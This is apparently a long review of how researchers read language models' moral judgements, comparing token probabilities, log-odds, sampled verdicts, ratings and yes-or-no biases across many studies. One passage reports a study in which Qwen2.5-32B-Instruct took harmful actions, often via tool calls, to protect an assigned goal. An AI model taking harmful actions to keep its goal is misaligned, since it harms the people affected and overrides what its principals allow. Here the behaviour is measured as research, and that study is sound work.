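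Saturation can also hide the effect of the question's wording. Suppose m is 0.1 for one wording and −0.1 for another, and s is 0.05 for both. For an act with a stance of zero, the probability of "wrong" is 0.88 with the first wording and 0.12 with the second. For an act with a stance of 0.6, it is above 0.9999 with both. A researcher who tested only clear cases would conclude that wording made no difference to this model.

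Huang fitted the curve to one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and then used it to predict how much the question's form would sway the model's answers on ten new dilemmas. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones, but the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results (0.20 for the effect of the answer word and 0.39 for the effect of the order of the options). The curve is therefore a useful summary of a set of cases, but it is unreliable for inferring a single stance from a single probability.

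Even a perfect estimate of the stance might not measure severity. The stance compares an act with its alternative, so it can be near zero when both are terrible. For example, a model might rate the doctor's lie and letting the patient die as equally terrible. Its stance would then be zero, and its yes-or-no answers would split about evenly, as they would if both options were trivial.

### What log-odds keep, and what they mix in

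Log-odds spread out probabilities near 0 and 1, so 0.98 and 0.999 become 3.9 and 6.9. If the curve above is right, and m and s are the same for both acts, that gap of 3 reflects a real difference in stance.

Saturation is common enough to matter. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) tested three small open-weight models on questions built from established collections of moral scenarios. The probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 for 59% of the items, although the collections label half of the acts as acceptable. Shi therefore scored answers by log-odds, which also helps if "acceptable" was unlikely only because the model tended to begin its answer with another word.

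Even differences in log-odds may not reflect differences in severity. In the example of the two lies, suppose the lie about the dishes has a stance of 0.2 and the doctor's lie has a stance of 0.4. If the model is very decided about the dishes (s = 0.05) and very undecided about the doctor (s = 1), the log-odds are 4.0 and 0.4, which give the probabilities of 0.98 and 0.60 in the first table. The log-odds are then ten times lower for the worse lie. Huang's fit uses a single s for all the dilemmas a model sees, but s may differ between two cases a researcher wants to compare. A stock phrase could have a similar effect. If a certain kind of act often appears next to the word "wrong" in training text, the model may give that word a very high probability however minor the act is.

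Shi's experiments also show that log-odds can change while the act stays the same. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, Shi found a pattern of internal activity that tracked whether a question appealed to a rule or to consequences. The pattern was almost unrelated to whether the act was acceptable (r = 0.03). For acceptable acts in questions that cited a rule, adding the pattern to the model's activity raised the log-odds of approval by 2.0 on average, two thirds of the log-odds gap between probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999.

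Researchers who can only count yes-or-no answers can hardly measure degrees of wrongness among clear wrongs, because the answers are nearly always the same. Suppose a model calls a lie wrong in 20 runs out of 20. If the chance of "acceptable" were 14%, the probability of 20 identical answers would be 0.86^20, or about 5%. So, by the usual 95% standard, the 20 answers rule out only chances above roughly 14%, and the true log-odds of "wrong" could be anything from 1.8 upwards. A model with a 0.98 probability of answering "wrong" would give 20 identical answers in about two thirds of such batches, and a model with a 0.999 probability would in 98% of them. Showing that the chance of "acceptable" was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 identical answers.

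### What does a wide spread of ratings mean?

Asking for a rating from 1 to 7 avoids some of this, because the digit can indicate severity. The spread of probability across the digits then seems to measure something else, and it is natural to read a wide spread as doubt. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow this reading, because the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering "wrong", so the spread adds no information beyond p.

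With ratings, the mean and the spread are only partly independent. Three models could all have an expected rating of 4 for the doctor's lie if one always answers 4, another answers 3, 4 or 5, and the third answers 1 half the time and 7 the other half. Only the first two treat the lie as moderately wrong. The third has a standard deviation of 3, the largest possible on this scale. The spread can't be large when the mean is near either end of the scale. If the expected rating is 6.9, for example, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.77. Ratings of serious wrongs will therefore tend to look confident whether or not the model is firm about them.

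The ratings may split between 1 and 7 because the story leaves out something important, such as whether the patient had asked the doctor to decide for her. If so, adding that fact should bring the ratings closer together. Or the model may have learned from text in which some writers condemn such lies and others defend them. Extra facts may then change the ratings little. A narrower spread, say over 5 and 6, might mean only that the model treats neighbouring digits as interchangeable. The shape of the distribution helps narrow down the explanations, but a researcher has to change the story or the question to distinguish between them.

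The idea that spread reflects disagreement in the training text is most plausible for base models, which have learned only to predict text. If 55% of the writers in the training data condemned the doctor, a good predictor should give condemnation a probability of around 0.55. Instruction tuning trains the model to do more than predict text, and seems to weaken this link. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 base models with their tuned versions on how well they predicted the spread of people's answers. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points (100 is a perfect match) where people mostly agreed, and lowered them where people were most divided. The correlation between disagreement and the benefit of tuning was −0.94. However, the study took token probabilities from the base models but asked the tuned ones to write down percentages, so some of the difference may come from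 the method.

### Does the probability match the share of people who would condemn the act?

The best-known test of this uses coin flips rather than moral judgments. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told models how biased a coin was and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads were often far from the stated bias. The models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the distribution in words.

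They found the same gap with real opinions on politics, culture and books. They measured error by total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. GPT-4's error was 0.23 when it stated the distribution of a group's answers, 0.28 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers and 0.55 when the researchers used its token probabilities. The token probabilities were less accurate than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.36.

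Those models are old now, but newer models have the same problem. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with a probability of 45%, and it answered "1" in only 2 of 100 runs. All eight models they tested gave whichever answer had the higher requested probability nearly every time. A very small s would produce this pattern. Raising the temperature to 2 made almost no difference to Gemini. A November 2026 survey, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, still lists the coin problem among current failures.

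Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) investigated the source of the problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. When asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 runs, though it described the split correctly when asked. For some targets, the log-odds between the top two answers exceeded 14. A 70/30 split needs log-odds of 0.85. To reduce them that far, a researcher would have to set the temperature to about 17, but the interface allows at most 2. Base models did better than their instruction-tuned versions in all three families they compared. In another family, OLMo-2, the average error grew with each stage of further training, from 0.24 to 0.44.

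The coin tests show that a model can represent a 70/30 split correctly while its token probabilities don't match that split. They don't quite settle the moral case, because they instruct a model to randomise, whereas a question about the doctor's lie asks for a verdict, and there is no obvious reason why the probability of a verdict should equal the share of people who agree with it. A probability of 0.98 for "wrong" is therefore poor evidence that the model expects nearly everyone to condemn the act.

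Asking the model to state the share usually works better. On 100 American opinion questions, one stated distribution per question had an error of 0.22, compared with 0.46 for answers collected from 100 simulated respondents. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that most general-purpose models matched human distributions better when they stated the distribution than when their answers were sampled. Centaur-70B, a model trained on behavioural experiments, was an exception, ranking second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

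However, stated distributions can score well by hedging. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated distributions and token probabilities with people's answers to the World Values Survey. Entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly, averaged 0.77 for people's answers, 0.83 to 0.87 for stated distributions, and only 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities. So the stated distributions were somewhat too flat and the token probabilities much too peaked. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-best match for one model's stated distributions. The model had seen almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly. The two methods were about equally good at finding the most popular answer, but when models had to predict a particular group's views, the methods disagreed about that answer on 37% of questions.

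Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tried to correct the distributions with human data. Before correction, stated distributions scored 80 out of 100 for similarity to people's answers, and repeated sampling scored 64. Afterwards, both scored about 85. Perhaps the sampled answers contained the right information on the wrong scale. But the correction may also have moved both methods' results toward a typical human distribution, which would raise their scores without showing much about either method.

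*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models' sampled verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas with those of Reddit commenters. The share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the commenters' share by 0.25 on average, and by about 0.34 where commenters were evenly split. The models did well where at least 90% of commenters agreed, but this doesn't show that they track the commenters' share. A model that always gave the majority verdict would be off by at most 0.10 in those cases, and by 0.50 in an even split.

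*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models choose between patients more rigidly than people do. One might object that comparing one model with a crowd is unfair, since one person asked 50 times would also repeat the same answer. The paper responds that many people consult the same model, so the range of its answers matters. That is a good reason to care about the comparison, but it doesn't make the response frequency an estimate of public opinion.

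Temperature scaling makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing all the log-odds by one number, which amounts to giving the model a larger s. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, tried it with Qwen2.5-7B on a collection of everyday moral conflicts. On a distance measure that runs from 0 to about 0.83, the raw option probabilities were 0.68 from people's judgements, and scaling reduced this to 0.52. A correction that learned from individual human ratings, and could adjust each case differently, reduced it to 0.35. Overconfidence therefore accounts for only part of the mismatch on these moral questions.

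## How often do the readouts disagree?

Readouts rarely disagree when a model must reply with a single number, but they can disagree on most questions when it can start its reply with any words. Researchers have measured disagreement rates from close to zero to about two thirds. Much of this variation depends on details unrelated to morality, such as whether the model opens with "Sure" or whether the question contains the word "not".

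### When the first token isn't the answer

Many early studies gave models multiple-choice questions and recorded which option letter had the highest probability of being the first token of the reply. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked whether that letter matched the answer the model then wrote. They used 414 survey questions about public issues and six chat models, three from the Llama 2 family and three from Mistral. They asked each model every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. A classifier identified the option chosen in each written reply, and in tests it agreed with human labels 99% of the time.

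The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% of the time for the largest (70 billion). The models used greedy decoding, so any reply that started with an answer letter started with the most probable one. The mismatches must therefore come almost entirely from replies that started with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six but didn't eliminate it.

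Refusals account for much of the disagreement. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer about half of the survey questions. Even when a model is about to refuse, one option letter is more probable than the others, so a program that compares only the letters will record an answer the model never gives. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the same model refused every question in the moral scenarios section, but its first-token probabilities would still have produced a verdict on each one.

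Some mismatches were unrelated to refusals. One version of the prompt gave the models an example of the answer format that ended in "Answer: C". With that prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread much more evenly over the options.

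The same group then tested exam questions, where a known correct answer makes it possible to tell which readout is wrong. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found mismatches on MMLU ranging from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Google's Gemma-7B. Gemma's written answers were right 50.8% of the time and its most probable first letters only 30.2%, not much better than guessing among four options. Gemma usually began its replies with "Answer:", so the letter came two tokens later. Reading the later token helped a little, but the written answers were still more robust.

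The researchers added typos, swapped words and shuffled the options, then measured how much the answers varied using entropy, which is 0 if the answer never changes. Shuffling the options gave Gemma an entropy of 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written ones. The Mistral model, whose first-token and written answers seldom differed, had an entropy of 0.52 for both. So written answers were more robust only where the two often differed. Written answers were also steadier for most models on the opinion questions in *My Answer is C*, though a model that refuses half the time may seem steadier partly because it repeats the same refusal.

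These models are now well out of date, and newer ones follow formatting instructions much better. The old results are mainly another reason to report the total probability of the allowed answers.

### When the model answers with only a number

In a study by Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) of six open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, nearly all the probability fell on allowed answers. The paper, *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, is about generics rather than moral judgement. Generics are statements about a kind of thing, such as "Ducks lay eggs", and how common a property is doesn't fully explain which ones people accept. "Lions have manes" sounds right and "Lions are male" doesn't, although more lions are male than have manes. The models rated how acceptable each statement was, from −3 to +3, and answered six other questions, including how common the property is and whether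 the statement claims more than it should.

The researchers then compared the rating each model wrote under greedy decoding with its expected rating, for 582 statements and all seven questions. The correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.99, depending on the model and the question. The written rating was the most probable one for between 58% and 99% of statements. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable rating for at least 95% of statements on every question. The lowest figure, 58%, came from OLMo-3-7B on the question about how common a property is.

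One reason greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer is that some numbers take several tokens. In an invented example, a model rates how common a property is from 0 to 100. It gives 95 a probability of 0.30, 80 and 85 a probability of 0.15 each, and 88 a probability of 0.10. The rest is spread thinly over numbers that start with digits other than 8 or 9. The most probable answer is 95. But if the model writes one digit at a time, greedy decoding starts with "8", which has a total probability of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for "9", and can then no longer reach 95. The same can happen with negative ratings if the minus sign is a separate token.

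The other reason is that, for some models, the prompts were split into tokens slightly differently in the two runs. Disagreement from either cause doesn't mean that the model writes one judgement while its probabilities favour another, so Abassy and colleagues treat the measured disagreement as an upper bound on such conflict.

Written ratings that match the most probable answer more often do not always correlate better with the expected rating. When OLMo rated whether statements claimed too much, it wrote its most probable answer 97% of the time, but the correlation with the expected rating was only 0.77. It probably wrote the same few ratings for most statements, so its written ratings did not reflect differences that still showed in the expected ratings. Qwen2.5-7B wrote its most probable answer only 73% of the time when it rated whether a property was characteristic of its kind, but the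 correlation was 0.96. Its written ratings must often have differed from the most probable rating, but usually not by enough to change the order of the statements.

The average of many sampled replies can come much closer to the expected rating than a single written answer does. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked models to rate from 1 to 5 how well statements about verbosity, caution and similar traits described them. These were also not moral questions. Each model answered each item 30 times at temperature 1, in a fixed format that allowed only a number. For the seven models with available token probabilities, the average of the 30 replies had a correlation of 0.999 with the expected rating.

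If the two scores differ only by chance, a correlation that high also means the replies varied little. The standard deviation of a model's replies to one item must have been about a quarter of the standard deviation of its average ratings across items. Averaging 10 replies instead of 30 would still have given a correlation of about 0.997, and a single reply would have given about 0.97.

Option probabilities can also predict a longer response if the model has already stated its choice. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* describes a test of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 252 conflicts in which the model could keep a goal only by doing something harmful. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a single letter, then had to act by calling one of two software tools. In some runs the researchers inserted the letter, so that they could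 also see what followed choices the model rarely made. The model took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the letter for harm and about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. The probability of the letter for harm was therefore nearly the same as the frequency of the harmful action. However, the letter was in the text the model was continuing, so the test shows only that the model acts consistently with a choice already stated, not what it would do if nobody had asked for the letter first.

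### When the form of the answer changes

The readouts no longer agreed when the same researchers also asked for the action directly. They wrote 94 of the conflicts as short fictional scenarios and changed only how the model had to respond. The model chose harm 37.5% of the time according to the option probabilities, in 47.8% of replies when it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to call a software tool.

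The last two figures include replies in which the model neither did the harm nor refused, which a choice between two letters doesn't allow. Without those replies, the model did the harm in 52.1% of the sentences and 84.9% of the tool calls. The option probabilities and the tool calls therefore differ by about 47 percentage points for the same model and the same facts. More samples would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

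The contrast is even sharper in Contreras's study, where two readouts of the same question agreed almost perfectly but two ways of asking about the same tendency didn't agree at all. Besides the statements, the models saw scenarios with four possible replies, written to measure the same tendencies, and picked the reply they would be most likely to give. If both formats measured the same thing, a model that scored high on caution in one should tend to score high in the other. But the two formats ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The scenario scores are cruder, because there were only five scenarios per tendency compared with 20 statements, but that probably isn't enough to explain a correlation of about zero.

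*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* provides similar evidence on a moral subject. In its scenarios, a government limits a right, for example by making national service compulsory. Eleven models rated each measure from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) and also responded to it in a paragraph, which GPT-4.1 scored on the same scale. In every language tested, the two sets of scores were similar for Qwen 2.5 72B and quite different for Llama 3.3 70B.

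Four people also rated 20 of the English scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings were 0.14 points above the human average, but its paragraphs were 0.60 below it. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings were 0.24 above the average and its paragraphs 0.85 above. Switching from ratings to paragraphs therefore made Claude look stricter by 0.74 points and Llama more permissive by 0.61. Across all eleven models, the average difference from the human ratings rose only from 0.22 to 0.29, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

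The researchers point out that no model's ratings differed significantly from the human ones, while nine models' paragraphs did, but this doesn't show that the ratings were closer. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.34 points above the human average without differing significantly, while Mistral Medium 3's paragraphs differed significantly at only 0.28 points above. The published differences also suggest that the two formats used different readouts. Every model's average rating is a multiple of 0.05, as it would be if the model gave 20 whole-number ratings. Expected ratings would almost certainly not produce this pattern. The paragraph scores averaged five replies per scenario. Single whole-number ratings are usually noisier than such averages, which makes the same distance from the human ratings harder to detect.

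Scoring the paragraphs also adds some disagreement. When two people scored 100 of them, their scores matched on 56 and were within one point of each other on 95.

### One reply, two verdicts

A single reply can produce two different verdicts, depending on how much of it the researcher reads. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B. The models judged short moral stories in six languages, with up to 105 stories in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, and 45 in Korean and French. The full set had 26 acceptable acts, 46 contested ones and 33 clear violations.

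The researchers varied both the question and the kind of answer they asked for. Some questions were plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") and some were negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"). Others offered both words ("wrong or right?") or ended in "or not?" The model had to answer with a free sentence, a sentence starting with a verdict word, a sentence starting with yes or no, or a letter that stood for a full statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did." Each question also appeared with the opposite word, so "wrong" became "right". A story's score was the share of replies on one side, such as those calling the act wrong, averaged over the two wordings. All the scores are therefore response frequencies, not token probabilities. The study uses "token" to mean the word or letter that opens the written reply.

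A fixed rule classified replies that started with yes or no by their first word, and Claude Sonnet 5 classified them by the whole sentence. The two classifications differed for 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. Both figures are averages over the 48 combinations of model and language, and exclude replies that took no clear side.

To find out which reading was wrong, the researchers gave a sample of the conflicting replies to three other judges, all Claude models set to reason at length. After negative questions, these judges agreed with the sentence reading in 93 to 96% of the conflicts, so the first word was misleading. After plain questions, they agreed with it only about half the time. About half of the 3.3% is therefore the original judge's error, and the first word misleads in perhaps 2% of replies or fewer.

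Negative questions hardly changed the models' verdicts. Story scores based on whole sentences after these questions had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from free sentences. Scores based on the first word of those replies had a median correlation of only 0.67 with the sentence scores, and the correlation was negative for some combinations of model and language. For plain questions, the first-word and sentence scores correlated at 0.99.

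"Yes" can mean two things after a negative question. If someone asks "Do you not agree with what Finn did?", a model that disagrees could answer "No, I don't agree" or, confirming the negative statement in the question, "Yes, that's right, I don't agree." Linguists usually describe English as working the first way and Japanese as working the second, while German and French have special words, *doch* and *si*, for contradicting a negative. Speakers of the same language often use both systems, depending on the phrasing and context. The fixed rule assumed the first system everywhere.

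Phrasing made a big difference even within English. The rule's assumption held for 97% of replies to questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" and 99% of replies to "Don't you think what Finn did was wrong?", but for only 22% of replies to questions like "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" A researcher who tried only the first two phrasings in English would see almost no problem. In Chinese, the assumption held for only 21% of replies to the closest counterpart of "Wasn't it wrong?" Models also differed. When asked in Japanese whether they did not oppose an act, Claude Opus 5 mostly used "yes" to mean that it opposed the act, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly used it to mean that it did not.

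Plain questions have a smaller problem. When the models had to start with yes or no, they leaned towards "no" in every language. On average, they gave a verdict such as "wrong" 22 percentage points less often when the question named that verdict than when it named the opposite. The effect was about 10 points for the two GPT models and 38 for Qwen. When they answered with a letter, they slightly favoured the second option and the statement that repeated the question's word. Huang and colleagues balanced these biases by averaging over both wordings and both orders. In a study with only one wording, the biases would appear as disagreement between readouts.

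Free sentences also gave less detailed scores than letters. A story's free-sentence score was exactly 0 or 1 in 81% of cases, meaning that every clear verdict went the same way, compared with 49% for letters. The gap is partly because the letter score averages over two orders of the options, which gives it more chances to be mixed. With only one order and one run per prompt, the letter score was 0 or 1 in 57% of cases, still well below 81%.

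The letters' in-between scores may not reflect finer judgement. Changing the word named in the question substantially changed the letter choices in 27% of cases, compared with 8% for free sentences, so many in-between scores arise because the wording tipped the answer. But wording may tip the answer mainly when the model is close to undecided, in which case the scores would still contain information about its stance. The researchers found some support for this. They subtracted what all the models had in common in each language, along with each model's own average, and checked which other set of scores each set most resembled. The closest match was the same model in another language for 39 of the 48 sets with letters, compared with 15 with free sentences and about 5 expected by chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the letter scores' greater detail could explain the difference, but they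 haven't shown that it does.

### Sampling noise, format and meaning

Huang and colleagues give three reasons why two readouts can differ. Sampling noise shrinks as the researcher collects more replies. Format effects come from the wording, the order of the options or the kind of answer allowed, and collecting more replies does not remove them. Mapping errors occur when the researcher's rule assigns the wrong meaning to a token. Rounding is another cause, because a single greedy rating keeps only one number from the distribution.

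| Source | What was compared | Models and material | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My Answer is C* | Most probable first letter and written answer | Llama 2 models, opinion questions | 13% to 66% differ | Format, mapping |
| *Look at the Text* | Most probable first letter and written answer | Four older models, exam questions | 10% to 57% differ | Format, mapping |
| Abassy and colleagues | Written rating and expected rating | Six small models, statements about kinds | Correlation 0.77 to 0.99 | Rounding |
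| Contreras | Average of 30 replies and expected rating | Seven models, self-descriptions | Correlation 0.999 | Sampling noise |
| *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* | Option probabilities and tool calls | One model, 94 conflicts | 38% and 85% harmful | Format |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Ratings and scored paragraphs | Eleven models, 20 English scenarios | Shifts from −0.74 to +0.61 points | Format |
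| Huang and colleagues | First word and whole sentence | Eight models, moral stories in six languages | 3.3% differ (plain), 31.3% (negative) | Mapping |

These rates can't be ranked, because the studies used different models, questions and measures. Within one study, a researcher can separate the causes of disagreement. Repeating the same prompt measures sampling noise. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, three runs of the same plain question, answered in free sentences, gave conflicting verdicts for only 2.5% of prompts. Changing one feature of the prompt measures a format effect, given enough runs. Reading the same replies in two ways isolates mapping errors.

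Collecting more replies reduces only sampling noise. Averaging over both wordings and both orders cancels out the effects of many response habits, but the researcher still has to decide whether a rating or a tool call is the right thing to measure. To fix a mapping error, the researcher has to read the rest of the reply or use answers that state the verdict in full.

### Why a high correlation can hide changed verdicts

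Two readouts can have a correlation above 0.9 and still give different verdicts on many individual cases. One reason is that correlation ignores a shift that affects every case equally. Suppose one readout scores five lies at 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.90 for wrongness, and another scores each of them 0.20 lower. The correlation is 1, but if any score above 0.5 counts as wrong, three of the lies count as wrong on the first readout and only one on the second.

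Easy cases can also raise the correlation. Suppose a study has 100 acts, and both readouts score 40 clear wrongs at 1 and 40 harmless acts at 0. The other 20 acts are contested. Each readout scores half of them at 0.3 and half at 0.7, and the two sets of scores for these acts are unrelated. The overall correlation is 0.96, although the readouts give opposite verdicts on about half of the contested acts.

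Real scores seem to show a similar but less extreme pattern. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, scores from free sentences and from letters had a median correlation of 0.92, with a typical difference of 0.10 per story on a scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers subtracted each language's average score for every story, and each model's average, the median correlation fell to 0.49. Most of the agreement came from patterns that all the models shared, such as condemning clear violations. The two readouts agreed much less about where a particular model differed from the others.

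The difference of 0.10 is also ambiguous. It could mean that one verdict in ten flipped completely, or that every score moved slightly and no verdict changed. A study that compares readouts should therefore report both the correlation and how many verdicts changed.

When a researcher changes one detail of a lie to see whether it matters to the model, counting changed verdicts may not be enough. The two versions are usually close in wrongness, so both can be rated wrong under both readouts even when the readouts differ on which is worse. The most relevant check is whether the difference between the two versions has the same sign and a similar size under each readout.

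## What besides the judgement moves a yes-or-no answer?

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that most of the models tested lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, whichever way the question is put. 404 Media's article about the experiments, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives the example of someone who is on an important call when their roommate runs into serious trouble. Language models tend to answer "no" both to "Do they leave the call to help?" and to "Do they stay on the call rather than help?", which gives no usable verdict.

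### The original experiments

In their first experiment, Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 Americans. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine were conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did.

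A bias toward doing nothing is easy to confuse with a bias toward answering "no". If the question is "Do you leave the call?", answering "no" also keeps things as they are. The second experiment, with 474 new participants, therefore included reworded questions in which the same choice required the opposite answer. The models' answers showed both biases, while people's answers showed only a weaker bias toward doing nothing.

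The third experiment, with 491 people, used everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit. People's choices differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. For the four models, the gap ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, which is large enough to change their advice in many close cases.

The last experiment compared versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the habit. The chatbot version had both preferences, but the base model and Centaur, the version trained on psychology experiments, had neither. This suggests that instruction tuning produces the habit, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

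Models' bias towards "yes" or "no" isn't simply copied from people, who tend to say "yes" whatever the truth. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) start from this finding about people in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. They tested 16 open-weight models on factual questions, not moral ones, and found that these models often had a bias of their own.

### Three explanations for one "no"

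Flipping the question can reveal a response bias but not its cause. When a prompt ends "Answer only with yes or no", a model may favour "no" because it rejects the proposal, because of the word itself, or because it is the last option. Researchers can average over both orders to correct for an order effect, and other labels might help if the word is the problem, though they can introduce biases of their own. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

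Huang, whose curve relates a model's stance to its yes-or-no answers, designed a set of questions to separate the three explanations. The questions use 20 dilemmas, nearly all taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. In each dilemma, the model can either follow a moral rule or take the cost-benefit course, which means breaking the rule or harming someone for the greater good. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, several of them at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of 23 configurations. Together they gave about 1.35 million replies, each in a fresh conversation. Some models refused to discuss the two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other 18. Having so many replies makes each average precise for these dilemmas, but provides little evidence of how far the results would carry over to new ones.

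The basic test is a pair of questions that differ in one word. One asks whether the model approves of the cost-benefit course, and the other whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability that it does so when that takes a "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the stance and b estimates the response habit. Both range from −1 to 1. A model that always endorses the course of action has z = 1 and b = 0, while a model that says "no" to everything has z = 0 and b = −1.

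Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 20% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 60% of the time (these numbers are invented). A researcher who asked only the first question would find the model 80 to 20 against the course, while one who asked only the second would find it 60 to 40 in favour. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the first result gives z + b = −0.6 and the second gives z − b = 0.2, so z is −0.2 and b is −0.4. The model therefore leans slightly against the course and more strongly towards answering "no".

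### Separating the word from its position

Huang also asked each question with the answers in the order "no or yes". A preference for the word "no" shifts answers toward "no" in both orders, while a preference for the last option shifts them toward "no" in one order and "yes" in the other. The average of the biases measured in the two orders is therefore the word effect, and half their difference is the position effect.

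Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias of any configuration. With "yes" first, b was −0.908, so the model said "no" to nearly everything. Huang's published word and position effects imply that b was −0.484 with "no" first. The calculation is

word = (−0.908 − 0.484) / 2 = −0.696

position = (−0.908 + 0.484) / 2 = −0.212

About three quarters of the original bias came from the word "no" and the rest from its position at the end. The split was more even for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, where the word contributed −0.40 and the position −0.33 to a total bias of −0.74.

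The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are reported to three decimals but are less certain than that. Each comparison needs four matching replies, one for each combination of question and order, and only 43% of the planned sets had four readable answers. When the model was asked whether it opposed the course and "no" came first, only 56% of replies were readable, compared with over 95% for both questions when "yes" came first. The unreadable replies may have leaned a different way. The bias is so large that its direction is hardly in doubt, but the exact split could be wrong.

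A more basic objection is that "approve" and "oppose" aren't perfect opposites. Someone who is neutral about a course of action can honestly say that they do neither, so answering "no" to both questions may be sensible rather than biased.

Huang gives a good reason to doubt that Sonnet 4.5 was expressing neutrality. If it were, it should still reject both statements when letters replace the words, for example with "A" for yes and "B" for no. Instead, its pull towards the affirmative answer was then +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, although this estimate covers only 11 dilemmas. The letters did introduce a new bias, as the model favoured B by 0.40 whichever answer B stood for. Models also nearly always pick a side when they can answer in their own words, which fits poorly with neutrality.

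### Attachment to the affirmative answer

Replacing the words with letters makes it possible to detect another habit, which Huang calls verdict attachment. This is a tendency to affirm (or reject) whatever the question proposes, regardless of which word or letter expresses that answer. Huang measured it by varying the verb, the meaning of each letter and the order of the answers, which gives eight forms of each question.

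GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning is the main example. With the words "yes" and "no", its bias was only −0.08 and could have been zero. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of all the configurations, which means it chose the affirmative letter about 71% of the time. A model that treated "approve" and "oppose" as opposites would do so exactly half the time, because each yes to one would go with a no to the other. Huang's figures imply that Luna chose the affirmative letter about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of the cost-benefit course, and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed it.

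The result also held with numerals, plus and minus signs, Chinese words for yes and no, and the phrases "I do" and "I do not". Huang concludes that a model with a large hidden bias can pass an ordinary test with flipped yes-or-no questions.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with how the scores work. In a plain yes-or-no question, the word effect includes any attachment to the affirmative answer, because "yes" is both the word and the affirmative answer. Luna's word effect was −0.03. If that included an attachment of +0.42, a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" would have to cancel it. Huang's other tests show no sign of such a pull. When Chinese words served as labels, and each could stand for either answer, Luna's pull towards the word for "yes" was about +0.02. With "I do" and "I do not", it was +0.29 towards "I do". The English word "no" might still have a different effect, but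 it seems at least as likely that part of the attachment comes from having to translate a verdict into a code, and is absent when the model can just say "yes" or "no".

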